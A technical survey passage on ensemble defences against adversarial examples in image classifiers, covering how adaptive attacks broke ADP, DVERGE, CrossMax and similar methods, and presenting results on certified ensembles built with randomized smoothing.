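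Eleven equally robust members with orthogonal gradients would have multiplied the perturbation needed to fool the classifier by 3.3, but the measured factor was 1.8. Even 1.8 is probably too high, because the attack on the ensemble aimed at a randomly chosen wrong digit, while the attack on the single classifier apparently accepted any wrong answer. When the chosen digit was one that the original is often confused with, the average perturbation was only 1.86.

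They also attacked feature squeezing, which runs one classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colour levels and a smoothed copy, and flags the image if the three sets of probabilities differ too much. On MNIST, beating the combination took a perturbation 23% larger than beating the colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10 it took a smaller one, 0.60 compared with 0.95. The attack on colour reduction alone had probably missed smaller perturbations, because an adversarial image that passes the combined check gets nearly the same probabilities in all three versions and so should usually fool the colour-reduced version too.

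The last defence combined three detectors of adversarial examples that other researchers had designed separately, and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. On CIFAR-10, a small perturbation, 0.18 on average, was still enough to fool all three, compared with 0.11 for the undefended network. He and colleagues attribute this to attacks transferring between the detectors, but the transfer was uneven. Attacks on two of the detectors fooled the third more than 90% of the time, while attacks on the third fooled the other two only about 20% of the time.

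### ADP and two other trained ensembles

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, three of which were ensembles. Nearly all the original papers included attacks adapted to their defence, but all thirteen defences turned out much weaker than reported.

Tramèr and colleagues tested ADP, which trains members to have different second guesses. They started with the released CIFAR-10 networks and Pang and colleagues' test code, then improved the attack one step at a time.

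| Attack on the ADP ensemble, ε = 0.01 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original PGD, 10 steps of ε/10 | 48% |
| Steps three times as long | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, repeated three times per image | 7% |
| Adding an attack that starts from a misclassified image | 5% |
| Repeating that attack | 0% |

The added attack, Brendel and Bethge (B&B), works in the opposite direction to PGD. It starts from a distant image that the ensemble already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original photograph. It probably helped because it doesn't depend on the gradient near the photograph, where PGD got stuck.

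So ADP's 25-point advantage over an ordinary ensemble came from an attack that was stopped too early. Tramèr and colleagues point out warning signs in the original results. At a budget of 0.02, ADP appeared to beat a leading adversarially trained network by 30.4% to 27.8%, which was unlikely for a method that never trains on attacks. Two versions of the same multi-step attack that differed only in their starting points also gave noticeably different results.

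Another ensemble used error-correcting codes. Each network answers a different yes-or-no question about the image, such as whether it belongs to one of five given classes, and the ensemble picks the class whose pattern of answers matches best. The networks solve different tasks, so their adversarial examples should not transfer. The original paper reported 57% accuracy at a budget of 0.031, and nearly 40% at 0.5. But a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image the same mid-grey, which limits any classifier to the 10% accuracy of guessing, so the paper's attack had clearly failed.

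The cause was that the code passed the networks' outputs through a chain of exponentials and logarithms, where rounding erased the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues removed most of the chain and used a margin-based loss, and accuracy fell below 20%. When they targeted each of the nine wrong classes separately, with five random starts each, accuracy fell below 5%.

The remaining ensemble, EMPIR, takes a majority vote of three networks that store their numbers with different precision. Its paper reported 13.5% accuracy at a budget of 0.1. Tramèr and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD on the average of the three networks' probabilities, which isn't the right target for a majority vote. Accuracy still fell to 1.5% at a budget of only 0.031, so it can't be higher than 1.5% at 0.1.

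### Why standard attacks overrate diverse ensembles

A longer attack was enough to break ADP. GAL and DVERGE were harder to test. *MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2022) found that evaluations with even strong standard attacks, including AutoAttack, considerably overestimated their robustness, and it gives two reasons.

These ensembles average their members' probabilities, and a confident member's probability hardly changes when its score does. With two classes, the same small drop in margin lowers a member's probability about 4,300 times as much when its margin is 1 as when it is 10. Confident members therefore have almost no effect on an attack that follows the gradient of the average, even if their boundaries are close.

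The other reason is the diversity itself. When members' gradients point in different directions, they partly cancel, and the ensemble's gradient becomes short or misleading. If the gradients of three linear members sum to zero, an attack on their average has no gradient to follow, but one perturbation can still fool two of them, and so the majority vote. Cancellation does make some ensembles harder to fool, as the geometry showed, but it also makes the usual attack worse at finding the perturbations that still work.

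MORA, an attack by Yu and colleagues, gives each member its own weight and updates the weights at every step. Members that are easier to attack get more weight, with ease of attack measured by how strongly the ensemble's output responds to that member's output. The attack can therefore concentrate on the members that will change the result. It also uses known improvements, such as momentum and targeting several wrong classes. For ensembles that vote, it replaces the vote with a smooth approximation that has a gradient.

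Under MORA, most of the ensemble defences tested had a robust accuracy at or near 0% at a budget of 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100. Accuracy was higher at 0.01 on CIFAR-10. In the MORA paper's plots for eight-member ensembles, accuracy falls from the originally reported 56% or so to roughly 40% for DVERGE, and from about 39% to roughly 15% for GAL. An ordinary eight-member ensemble kept 2.8% at that budget in Yang and colleagues' tests, so both methods still improve on it.

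MORA could also fool ADP, GAL and DVERGE ensembles while most of their eight members were still right, whereas the overlap argument assumes that an attack has to fool most members. But Yu and colleagues showed this for ensembles that average scores, and the papers that introduced the three methods averaged probabilities. Averaging probabilities limits how much a few badly fooled members can shift the average, so this result doesn't show how often a probability-averaging ensemble fails while most of its members are right.

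### An ensemble inside one network

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) looked for diversity inside a single network. They attached a small linear classifier to each layer of a ResNet152, a deep image network, and treated these classifiers as the ensemble's members. Transfer was again low, this time between parts of the same model. Attacks on an early layer barely affected the predictions from middle and late layers, and attacks on late layers barely affected the earlier ones. When an attack made the final layer classify a dog as a car, most of the earlier layers still classified it as a dog.

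The network also receives each image at four resolutions at once, from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4, with random noise, shifts and small changes in colour and contrast added to each copy.

To combine the members, Fort and Lakshminarayanan designed a rule called CrossMax, which limits the influence of any overconfident one:

1. Subtract each member's highest score from all its scores, so that every member's favourite class gets 0.
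2. For each class, subtract the highest value that any member now gives it.
3. For each class, output the median of the members' values, or the third-highest when the members are layers of one network.

Suppose one member scores frog at 2 and deer at 12, while two others each score frog at 5 and deer at 3. The first member raises the average for deer to 6, above frog's 4. With CrossMax, the median is 0 for frog and −2 for deer, so the ensemble predicts frog.

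Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the defence with the version of AutoAttack made for randomised models, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. An ensemble of three of their networks kept 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without any adversarial training. The best entries on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, reached 74% and 43%. They also argued that attacks on the network produce changes people can interpret, which earlier work had associated with real robustness.

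Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained single networks with the released code and found two signs of gradient masking. The loss around an image had many sharp spikes, mostly due to the random noise. As a check, they also retrained the last layer so that every input was guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found one for only 60% of inputs, so it was too weak to support conclusions about the real defence.

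CrossMax was the other obstacle. At any point its output depends on only a few of the members' scores, and which ones they are keeps changing as the attacker moves. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had seen this as an advantage because it keeps changing the attacker's target, but it also makes the gradient at one point a poor guide to the gradient at the next. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average while they built the perturbations, then tested them on the real defence. The table gives accuracy on 100 test images. From PGD onwards, each row adds to the attack in the row above.

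| Attack, ε = 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Built against the plain average | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over several random runs | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging, more steps, a margin-based loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Combining this with a second adapted attack lowered the figures slightly, to 10.9% and 13.6%. All the techniques were already known.

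The first version of this re-evaluation, from November 2024, contained an error and reported accuracy near zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds and applied the perturbation budget in each round to the previous round's result instead of the original image. The perturbation was already about 30/255 after four rounds and could reach 160/255 after 20. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake, and the figures in the table come from their corrected version.

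Fort ran his own attack within the proper limit on a larger version that uses all 54 layers, and reported a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. This doesn't contradict the corrected 14%, which is for a different model. Both figures are far below the 48% originally reported for the defence.

He also argued that some of the successful attacks should not count, because they change what people see. At a lecture, the audience agreed with the network that an altered house was a road and an altered sea was a mountain, but this test covered only two images and the audience chose from a short list of answers. For such changes to explain the whole gap between 14% and 48% on CIFAR-100, about two thirds of the images that the attack flipped would have to look like a different class to people too. Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their perturbations were interpretable.

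In *Evaluate CrossMax Ensemble*, Keller Jordan tested CrossMax on separately trained networks, which is closer to an ordinary ensemble. The networks had no defense other than this combining rule. Attacks built against the plain average of the same networks reduced the CrossMax ensemble's robust accuracy from about 77% to about 2%.

### Defences that nobody has attacked this way yet

Newer papers often still measure transfer when they need to test a joint attack on all members. The transfer results in *CEAR*, for example, come from attacks aimed at one network at a time. *Learning from Peers* criticises methods like DVERGE for training each member against its own vulnerabilities and ignoring those of the ensemble as a whole. The criticism is fair, and MORA's results support it. But *Learning from Peers* itself relies partly on comparing attacks generated on single members, and it takes the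 lowest success rates in that comparison as a sign of the best defence.

*Dynamic ensemble selection based on Deep Neural Network Uncertainty Estimation* (2023) describes a defence that changes which members it uses. When the attacker knew every member's parameters and attacked their average, the defence was weak against everything except a one-step attack. The paper calls this an extreme case, and notes that switching members makes their gradients harder to find without making any member more robust.

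Randomised defences are the hardest to judge. DRIFT's accuracy was still falling when Guesmi and Shafique stopped adding samples to the attacker's gradient estimate, so their last figure is an upper limit. *DIGN* (November 2026), which cites DRIFT as a precedent, adds random noise to the input and trains the network's internal response to that noise, without an explicit penalty on gradient alignment. It sets out to attack the complete defence and to state how many random runs the attacker averages over, which is better practice. However, an attacker who uses more runs, or who goes through the outcomes in turn as ARC does, might still do better.

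### Which claims survive

GAL's original claim was only about transfer attacks, so white-box re-evaluations don't contradict it. DVERGE with eight members also resists transfer attacks, though its accuracy halved when the attacker trained the substitutes the same way. ADP has almost no resistance to them. Robustness to transfer attacks lasts only as long as the parameters stay secret and the attacker's substitute is a poor match.

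Some methods keep some white-box robustness at small budgets. DVERGE keeps roughly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.01, far more than an ordinary ensemble does. But 0.01 is only about 2.5 of the 256 brightness levels, and most of the defences had lost nearly all their accuracy at 0.02. Under PGD, the attacker appeared to need about four times the budget against eight-member DVERGE as against an ordinary ensemble. If DVERGE is among the ensembles that MORA reduced to about zero at 0.02, the true factor is closer to two.

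At the standard budget of 8/255, none of these ensembles has kept a large gain without adversarial training. "Ensemble everything everywhere" did best, with 11% to 14% accuracy under the corrected attack, and its random noise may account for some of that.

### Testing an ensemble defence

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is final, by someone who knows how it works and is limited only by the stated budget. Against an ensemble, such an attack targets the combined output that users get, including any random choice and any rule for refusing to answer. If part of the defence has no useful gradient, the attacker can replace that part while building the perturbation, but should test the result on the unmodified defence.

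AutoAttack is a reasonable starting point. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) describes it as a suite of two versions of PGD with automatic step sizes and different losses, an attack that searches for the nearest decision boundary, and Square, which needs no gradients. The variety matters because an ensemble can accidentally make an attack that uses only one loss fail, for example when confident members flatten the cross-entropy gradient. But AutoAttack can't weight the members separately, and when it detects a randomised model it only prints a warning that is easy to miss. On CIFAR-100 it left "Ensemble everything everywhere" with 48% accuracy, more than three times what the adapted attack left.

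An evaluation should therefore combine the attack on the whole ensemble with attacks that treat members individually. If the ensemble averages its members, these attacks should reweight the members as MORA does. If the members vote, the attacks should try to fool just enough of them to change the result. If the ensemble picks a member at random, they should attack each member in turn.

Gradient-free attacks are a useful check on the results of gradient-based attacks, because masked gradients don't affect them. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted models for Enhancing Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2024) tested an ensemble of four vision transformers, each protected by encryption, that resisted the white-box attacks in AutoAttack but fell to Square, which is gradient-free. Square has less information than the white-box attacks, so its success means they had missed adversarial examples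 that existed. The paper proposed picking members at random as a fix. Accuracy under AutoAttack then stayed high, but AutoAttack is a weak test of randomised defences.

Researchers should also increase the number of steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling. For the top-ranked CIFAR-10 defences, *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) found that going from one strong attack to 17 changed robust accuracy by less than one percentage point. For ADP, better settings for the same PGD attack lowered robust accuracy by 41 points, so the original figure mainly reflected how the attack was configured.

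Testing at several budgets catches other failures of the attack. Accuracy must never rise as the budget grows, and it must drop to the level of guessing by a budget of 0.5. *Adversarial Frontiers* argues that a failed attack can be mistaken for robustness when only one budget is tested, and recommends reporting the whole curve of accuracy against budget.

Scoring attacks separately can also overstate robustness. Suppose two attacks each fool the ensemble on half the images, but on different halves. Reporting only the better attack gives 50% robust accuracy, while counting an image as correct only if the ensemble withstands both gives 0%. The second figure is the right one, because a real attacker could use both attacks. Small samples also make results uncertain. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's 72% came from 128 images, so its standard error is about four percentage points, twice the gap between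 that result and the leaderboard's best.

The attack needs testing too. After their own mistake, Zhang and colleagues saved the final adversarial images to disk, then used a separate script to compare them with the original images and test them on the original defence. Such a check takes a few lines of code and would have caught perturbations 20 times too large.

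## What does diversity add when each member is already robust?

Diversity alone gives little protection at the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, so the obvious remedy is to use members that are each hard to fool. Adversarial training shrinks each member's whole adversarial subspace, while diversity shrinks only the part the members share.

In linear geometry, the gains from robustness and diversity multiply. Suppose adversarial training doubles the distance to each of three members' boundaries. If their gradients stay orthogonal, fooling all three takes a step 2 × 1.73 = 3.46 times as long as fooling one ordinary member. But if robust members come to rely on the same features and the cosine between their gradients rises to 0.5, the factor is only 2 × 1.225 = 2.45. Adding DVERGE to adversarial training lowered white-box accuracy by eight points at the usual budget, a sign that diversity and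 robustness can conflict.

### Smoother members share more weaknesses

*LOTOS* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2024) found a similar conflict when it limited the members' Lipschitz constants. A model's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. If the constant is 1 and the margin is 2, no ℓ2 perturbation shorter than 1.41 can change the answer, because a perturbation can close the gap between two scores by at most √2 times its length. A network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so *LOTOS* clipped each layer to prevent it from stretching any input by more than a chosen factor.

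As they lowered the factor, individual ResNet-18 networks became more robust, but attacks that fooled one network became more likely to fool another. They counted transfer only on images that both networks had classified correctly and where the attack fooled the first, so the rise is not a by-product of attacks succeeding less often.

They suggest that clipping restricts the weights, so separately trained networks end up more alike. They also prove that if each model's loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, the two average losses under an attack of size ε differ by at most 2Lε plus their difference on unaltered images. This bound is weak support compared with the measurements, because a small L also limits how far the attack can raise either loss, and the bound would hold even if the attack fooled neither model.

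In his 2025 thesis, *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny treats the extra transfer as an advantage for unlearning. One of his methods makes a model forget some of its training data by fine-tuning it on adversarial examples, and the method works better when those examples would also fool a model retrained without the data.

LOTOS adds a training penalty for ensembles. Each layer stretches some input directions more than others, and an attacker gains most by pushing along the ones it stretches most. LOTOS takes the direction that a layer of member B stretches most and feeds it to the corresponding layer of member A. The penalty grows if A's output is longer than an allowed length. LOTOS does this in both directions for every pair of members, so the members learn to be sensitive to different directions.

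One direction per layer was enough. Using 15 lowered transfer by less than one more percentage point, and using 20 or more made training worse. The researchers give a theorem to explain why one is enough for convolutional layers, but its bound is weak. For a 3-by-3 filter on a single-channel 32-by-32 image, with the largest filter weights that a stretch limit of 1 allows, the bound falls below that limit for only the top four of 1,024 directions. Applying the penalty to the first layer alone worked about as well as applying it to all of them. This allows members to have different architectures, since every first layer receives the same image.

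The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-18 ensembles on CIFAR-10 under transfer attacks from separately trained networks. Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs, makes clipping less precise, so the researchers also tested networks without it.

| Ensemble | No clipping | Clipping | Clipping and LOTOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three members | 30.3% | 35.2% | 36.3% |
| Three members, trained with TRS | 30.8% | 35.9% | 41.5% |
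| Three members, adversarially trained | 60.1% | 60.9% | 61.7% |
| Three members, no batch normalisation | 16.4% | 26.4% | 32.2% |
| Nine members, no batch normalisation | 17.0% | 27.5% | 45.1% |

The last row is the best evidence that diversity adds robustness beyond that of the individual members. A single clipped network kept 26.2% accuracy, and adding eight more raised that by only about one point, but an ensemble of nine networks trained with LOTOS kept 45.1%. In the first row, however, clipping accounts for about five of the six points gained.

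Adversarial training nearly removed the benefit of LOTOS, which added 0.8 points to clipped, adversarially trained members, less than the variation between runs. Even this may not be a hard test, because the adversarial training was probably mild: these ensembles were about 93% accurate on unaltered images, compared with 79% for the adversarially trained ensemble in the DVERGE experiments. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also tested whole ensembles only with transfer attacks, so a white-box attack could lower every figure in the table.

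### Members that divide the work

A majority vote classifies an attacked image correctly only if more than half of the members do. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Synergy-of-Experts*, consider this a waste of capacity, because robust classification already needs more capacity than ordinary classification. They would rather have one member handle each difficult image, leaving the others free to handle different ones. If the system always used the answer of a member that was right, an attack would have to fool every member, as the overlap argument assumes.

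They prove that using the best member for each input is at least as accurate as voting, since a vote can be correct only if at least one member is. Finding the best member requires the true label, which is unavailable when the ensemble is in use, so they give each member a second output that estimates the probability it assigns to the true class. The system then follows the member with the highest estimate.

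During training, they first attack each member separately and assign each altered image mainly to the member that already has the lowest loss on it. The assignment is gradual because a strict rule could leave one member doing all the learning. They then attack the whole system, switching targets whenever the most trusted member changes. This second stage finds perturbations that fool every member without being the worst for any one of them.

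The system is vulnerable to errors in its confidence estimates because it uses the answer of the member with the highest estimate. If two members are right with an estimated confidence of 0.8 and an attacker makes the third wrong with an estimated confidence of 0.9, the system gives the wrong answer, although a vote would have been right. Cui and colleagues report better results than earlier ensembles under white-box and transfer attacks, but the results of a retest were less favourable.

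Deng and Mu (2023) ran that retest in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*. They trained eight ResNet-20 members with each of several methods and ran AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. When the ensemble followed whichever member gave any class the highest probability, instead of averaging the members' outputs, accuracy fell from 32.7% to 18.4% for Synergy-of-Experts, from 36.8% to 9.3% for GAL and from 39.2% to 35.2% for DVERGE. (GAL without adversarial training had kept 0% in Guo and colleagues' test, so the training here presumably included adversarial examples.) The highest-probability rule is close to the one Cui and colleagues propose, but it uses the members' raw probabilities where Cui and colleagues use a trained estimate, so the retest may understate their method. It still shows how easily an attacker can exploit one overconfident member.

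*Learning from Peers* describes another way for members to cooperate, called collaborative ensemble adversarial training, or CEAT. In an ensemble of three, if members B and C disagree about an image, member A decides the vote. CEAT therefore gives such images more weight when it trains A. It attacks the whole ensemble to make the training images, then penalises A for changing its output between the original and the attacked image. The weight on that penalty is

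e^(μ × the difference between the probabilities that B and C give the true class)

With μ = 5, the weight is 55 if B gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and C gives it 0.1, and 1.6 if their probabilities for that class differ by 0.1. A similar term covers unaltered images. No part of the method rewards members for being different.

On CIFAR-10 with an attack budget of 0.031, CEAT reached 51.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and 85.7% on unaltered images. DVERGE reached 44.3% and 85.4%, and FASTEN, the best earlier method, reached 47.7% and 81.2%. Adding CEAT's penalties to GAL raised its robust accuracy from 34.7% to 44.2% and also raised its accuracy on unaltered images. Part of the gain may come from the penalty itself rather than from cooperation, because TRADES uses a similar penalty to make a single network more robust. Training with the same penalty weighted equally across all images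 would show how much the cooperation adds.

### When two networks provably beat one

Deng and Mu also offer a theory of why an ensemble of robust networks should be better than one. Adversarial training flattens a network's loss, so the network's output can't change quickly between two nearby images. If a cat photograph and a dog photograph lie very close together, a smooth network tends to give both the same label and get one wrong. Deng and Mu call these images an ambiguous pair.

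Suppose member A gives the cat photograph a cat probability of 0.7 and the dog photograph a cat probability of 0.55, so it calls both of them cats. Member B gives the dog photograph a dog probability of 0.7 and the cat photograph a dog probability of 0.55, so it calls both of them dogs. Each member gets one image right. Averaging their probabilities gives the cat photograph a cat probability of (0.7 + 0.45)/2 = 0.575 and, by symmetry, the dog photograph a dog probability of 0.575, so the ensemble gets both right.

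If both members lean towards "cat", their average makes the same mistake. If each member independently leans each way half the time, the expected error on the pair falls from 50% to 25%. The ensemble therefore gains only because its members sometimes fail on different images.

The theorem states that, averaged over classifiers and ambiguous pairs, an ensemble of two has a lower error than a single classifier. It holds for averaged probabilities and for the rule that follows the highest one, and it rests on these assumptions:

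- The classifiers are multilayer perceptrons, which are plain fully connected networks, and there are limits on their curvature and weights.
- The two images in a pair are close together, and the permitted distance shrinks as the curvature limit or the number of classes grows.
- For each image in a pair, a classifier has at least a 42.5% chance of getting that image right with a high score while giving the other image the same label with a lower score. A classifier therefore gets exactly one of the two right at least 85% of the time.
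- The classifier spreads little probability over the remaining classes.

The theorem concerns error on images that no attacker has altered, so it guarantees nothing about robust accuracy. It also compares two networks with a single network the same size as each of them, and leaves out the larger network a developer could train instead. Deng and Mu are working on extending it beyond two perceptrons.

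The iGAT training method starts from an existing ensemble and generates adversarial images by attacking the ensemble as a whole. It gives each image to one member, chosen at random with a strong preference for members that already do well on that image. With eight members, the best one on an image receives it about 50% of the time, the second best 25%, and the worst 0.4%. When the ensemble is wrong, an added penalty lowers the highest probability that any member gives to any class.

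iGAT raised ADP's accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 from 35.5% to 40.4%, Synergy-of-Experts' by 1.8 points and DVERGE's by 0.3 points. The advertised improvement of "up to 17%" is relative and refers to ADP's rise from 39.6% to 46.3% under PGD. Specialisation seems to help, because accuracy under PGD was 41.3% when each image went to the members worst at it and 42.6% when images were assigned at random.

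This comparison omits plain adversarial training. In the DVERGE experiments, an ensemble of eight adversarially trained ResNet-20s kept 48.9% accuracy under a longer PGD attack with a nearly identical perturbation budget. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 79.4%, against 85.0% for ADP with iGAT. Training details differ, but iGAT seems to have improved accuracy on unaltered images more than robustness.

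### Certified ensembles

A certificate like those of Jonas and Evans rules out every perturbation within a stated radius, so it settles the question of whether the attack was strong enough. The usual method for large networks is randomized smoothing. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and outputs the most common class. If that class has probability p under the noise and p is above one half, the certified ℓ2 radius is

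σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.64 for p = 0.9 and 1.16 for p = 0.99. Certified accuracy at a radius is the share of test images that the model gets right with a certificate at least that large.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, worked out when an averaging ensemble is robust within a radius r. Let β again limit how quickly each member's gradients can change. The ensemble is certainly robust if, for every wrong class,

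length of the average margin gradient ≤ (average margin)/r − βr

and it can be robust only if the same inequality holds with +βr in place of −βr. For linear members, where β is 0, this gives the same radius as the earlier geometry, such as 1.73 for three members with orthogonal gradients of length 1 and margins of 1. If the same members have a β of 0.05, robustness is certain up to 1.53 and impossible beyond 2.12, and the condition doesn't decide between them.

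The condition is easier to meet when the margins are large and the average gradient is short, and diverse gradients shorten the average. A penalty that makes the gradients more diverse but halves every margin increases the radius only if it more than halves the length of the average gradient.

Smoothing limits every member's curvature to β = 2/σ², but that limit is too loose for the condition to produce useful certificates. With σ = 1, the condition could never certify a radius above 0.71, even with full confidence and complete cancellation. The researchers therefore use the theory to design the training, and certify the finished ensemble by ordinary randomized smoothing.

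Their method, Diversity-Regularized Training (DRT), adds two penalties for each pair of members that both classify a noisy training image correctly. The first is the length of the sum of the two members' margin gradients, which falls if the gradients become shorter or point in opposing directions. The second penalizes small margins. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-110 members, using the best noise level for each radius.

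| Model | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, adversarially trained with noise | 68.9% | 54.4% | 34.8% | 21.9% | 15.7% |
| Average of three such networks | 71.8% | 57.8% | 36.2% | 24.2% | 16.0% |
| Average of three, with DRT | 72.6% | 60.2% | 39.5% | 30.3% | 20.3% |
| One network trained with MACER | 79.5% | 55.6% | 35.0% | 23.4% | 17.5% |

MACER trains a single network directly for a large certified radius, and it nearly matched or beat the ordinary average of three networks at r = 1.5 and above. DRT added six points to the ordinary average at r = 1.5. This gain is better evidence for diversity than most attack-based results, because the members were already robust and no stronger attack can invalidate a certificate. It still doesn't isolate the effect of diversity, since DRT also raises margins and can shorten gradients. Each penalty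 helped when tested alone, and the gradient penalty mattered more at large radii.

The gain was smaller on ImageNet. DRT raised certified accuracy from 28.2% to 30.4% at r = 2.0 but made no difference at r = 1.0, and accuracy at r = 0 fell from 55.2% to 49.8%.

Yang, Li and colleagues also compared averaging with following the member with the largest margin. In theory, averaging is better when attacks rarely transfer between members, and the largest-margin rule when they often do. In their experiments the two were almost equal, at 30.3% and 30.4% for DRT at r = 1.5.

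Certifying members one at a time, which Jonas and Evans describe as the simplest approach, does not account for diversity. Under a unanimous vote, an ensemble is safe on an image if no single perturbation fools every member. But if each member can be fooled by some perturbation of that image, none of them can be certified there. Individual certificates may therefore greatly underestimate the robustness of an ensemble whose members have different weaknesses.

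*CEAR* (June 2026) tested the choice of combination rule more closely. Its ensembles have five members, each trained to imitate a teacher network on noisy images. The full method also varies the noise level between members to add diversity. One rule outputs the geometric median of the members' probability lists, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A minority of corrupted members can't move this point far. The other rule averages the lists, weighting each member by its certified accuracy on held-out images. SWEEN, an earlier method, also uses a weighted average. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

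| Members and rule | σ = 0.25, r = 0.5 | σ = 0.25, r = 0.75 | σ = 1, r = 1.0 | σ = 1, r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 37% | 22% | 11% | 6% |
| SWEEN, five members | 46% | 30% | 16% | 9% |
| Same noise, geometric median | 51% | 31% | 16% | 11% |
| Same noise, weighted average | 47% | 31% | 15% | 8% |
| Varied noise, geometric median | 45% | 33% | 18% | 12% |
| Varied noise, weighted average | 49% | 36% | 20% | 15% |

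The geometric median did best at small radii, where the members are confident and mostly agree. At larger radii the weighted average with varied noise was ahead, and varying the noise nearly doubled its certified accuracy at r = 1.5. However, the single-network baseline in *CEAR* is weak. Yang, Li and colleagues reported 47.4% at r = 0.5 for a single ResNet-110 trained with noise, ten points above that baseline. Their three-member ensemble, trained with DRT and the same kind of noise, reached 57.9%, more than any of the five-member ensembles in *CEAR*, which does not compare against DRT.

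### Against a single network of the same size

Nearly all these results compare several networks with one. The ensembles in *CEAR* take about five times as long to run as the single network, 162 to 171 seconds for 10,000 images compared with 33. A developer could use the same computation to run one larger network, which would also become more robust if robustness needs extra capacity.

The best single networks are much more robust than the ensembles in these experiments. Under AutoAttack, CEAT kept 51.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 27.7% on CIFAR-100, and the best iGAT ensembles kept 40.4% and 18.6%. By 2024, RobustBench's leaders had reached 74% and 43% at essentially the same perturbation budget. This gap is weak evidence about diversity itself, because the leading networks are much larger than eight ResNet-20s combined and were trained on much more data. But it does show that diversity has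 so far been tested mostly on weak members, which have more room for improvement.

Few comparisons of ensembles with single networks take size into account, and in those that do, several small networks did better than one large one. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) presents RobBoost, which chooses the members' weights to maximise a guaranteed lower bound on the ensemble's margin. Its CIFAR-10 ensemble, 10 megabytes in total, had higher certified and ordinary accuracy than a single certified network of 40 megabytes. But the larger network performed poorly, with 28.7% accuracy on unaltered images and 21.8% certified accuracy. When RobBoost combined five members that were about equally robust, the best weights were close to equal and the method did little better than a plain average.

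*Robust Mixture of Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) divides a single network into parts called experts, and a small router chooses which of them process each image. Adversarially training the router and the experts in alternation made the network 1% to 4% more robust than the undivided original, with less than half the computation per image. Like Synergy-of-Experts, the method relies on specialisation, since only the chosen experts have to be right.
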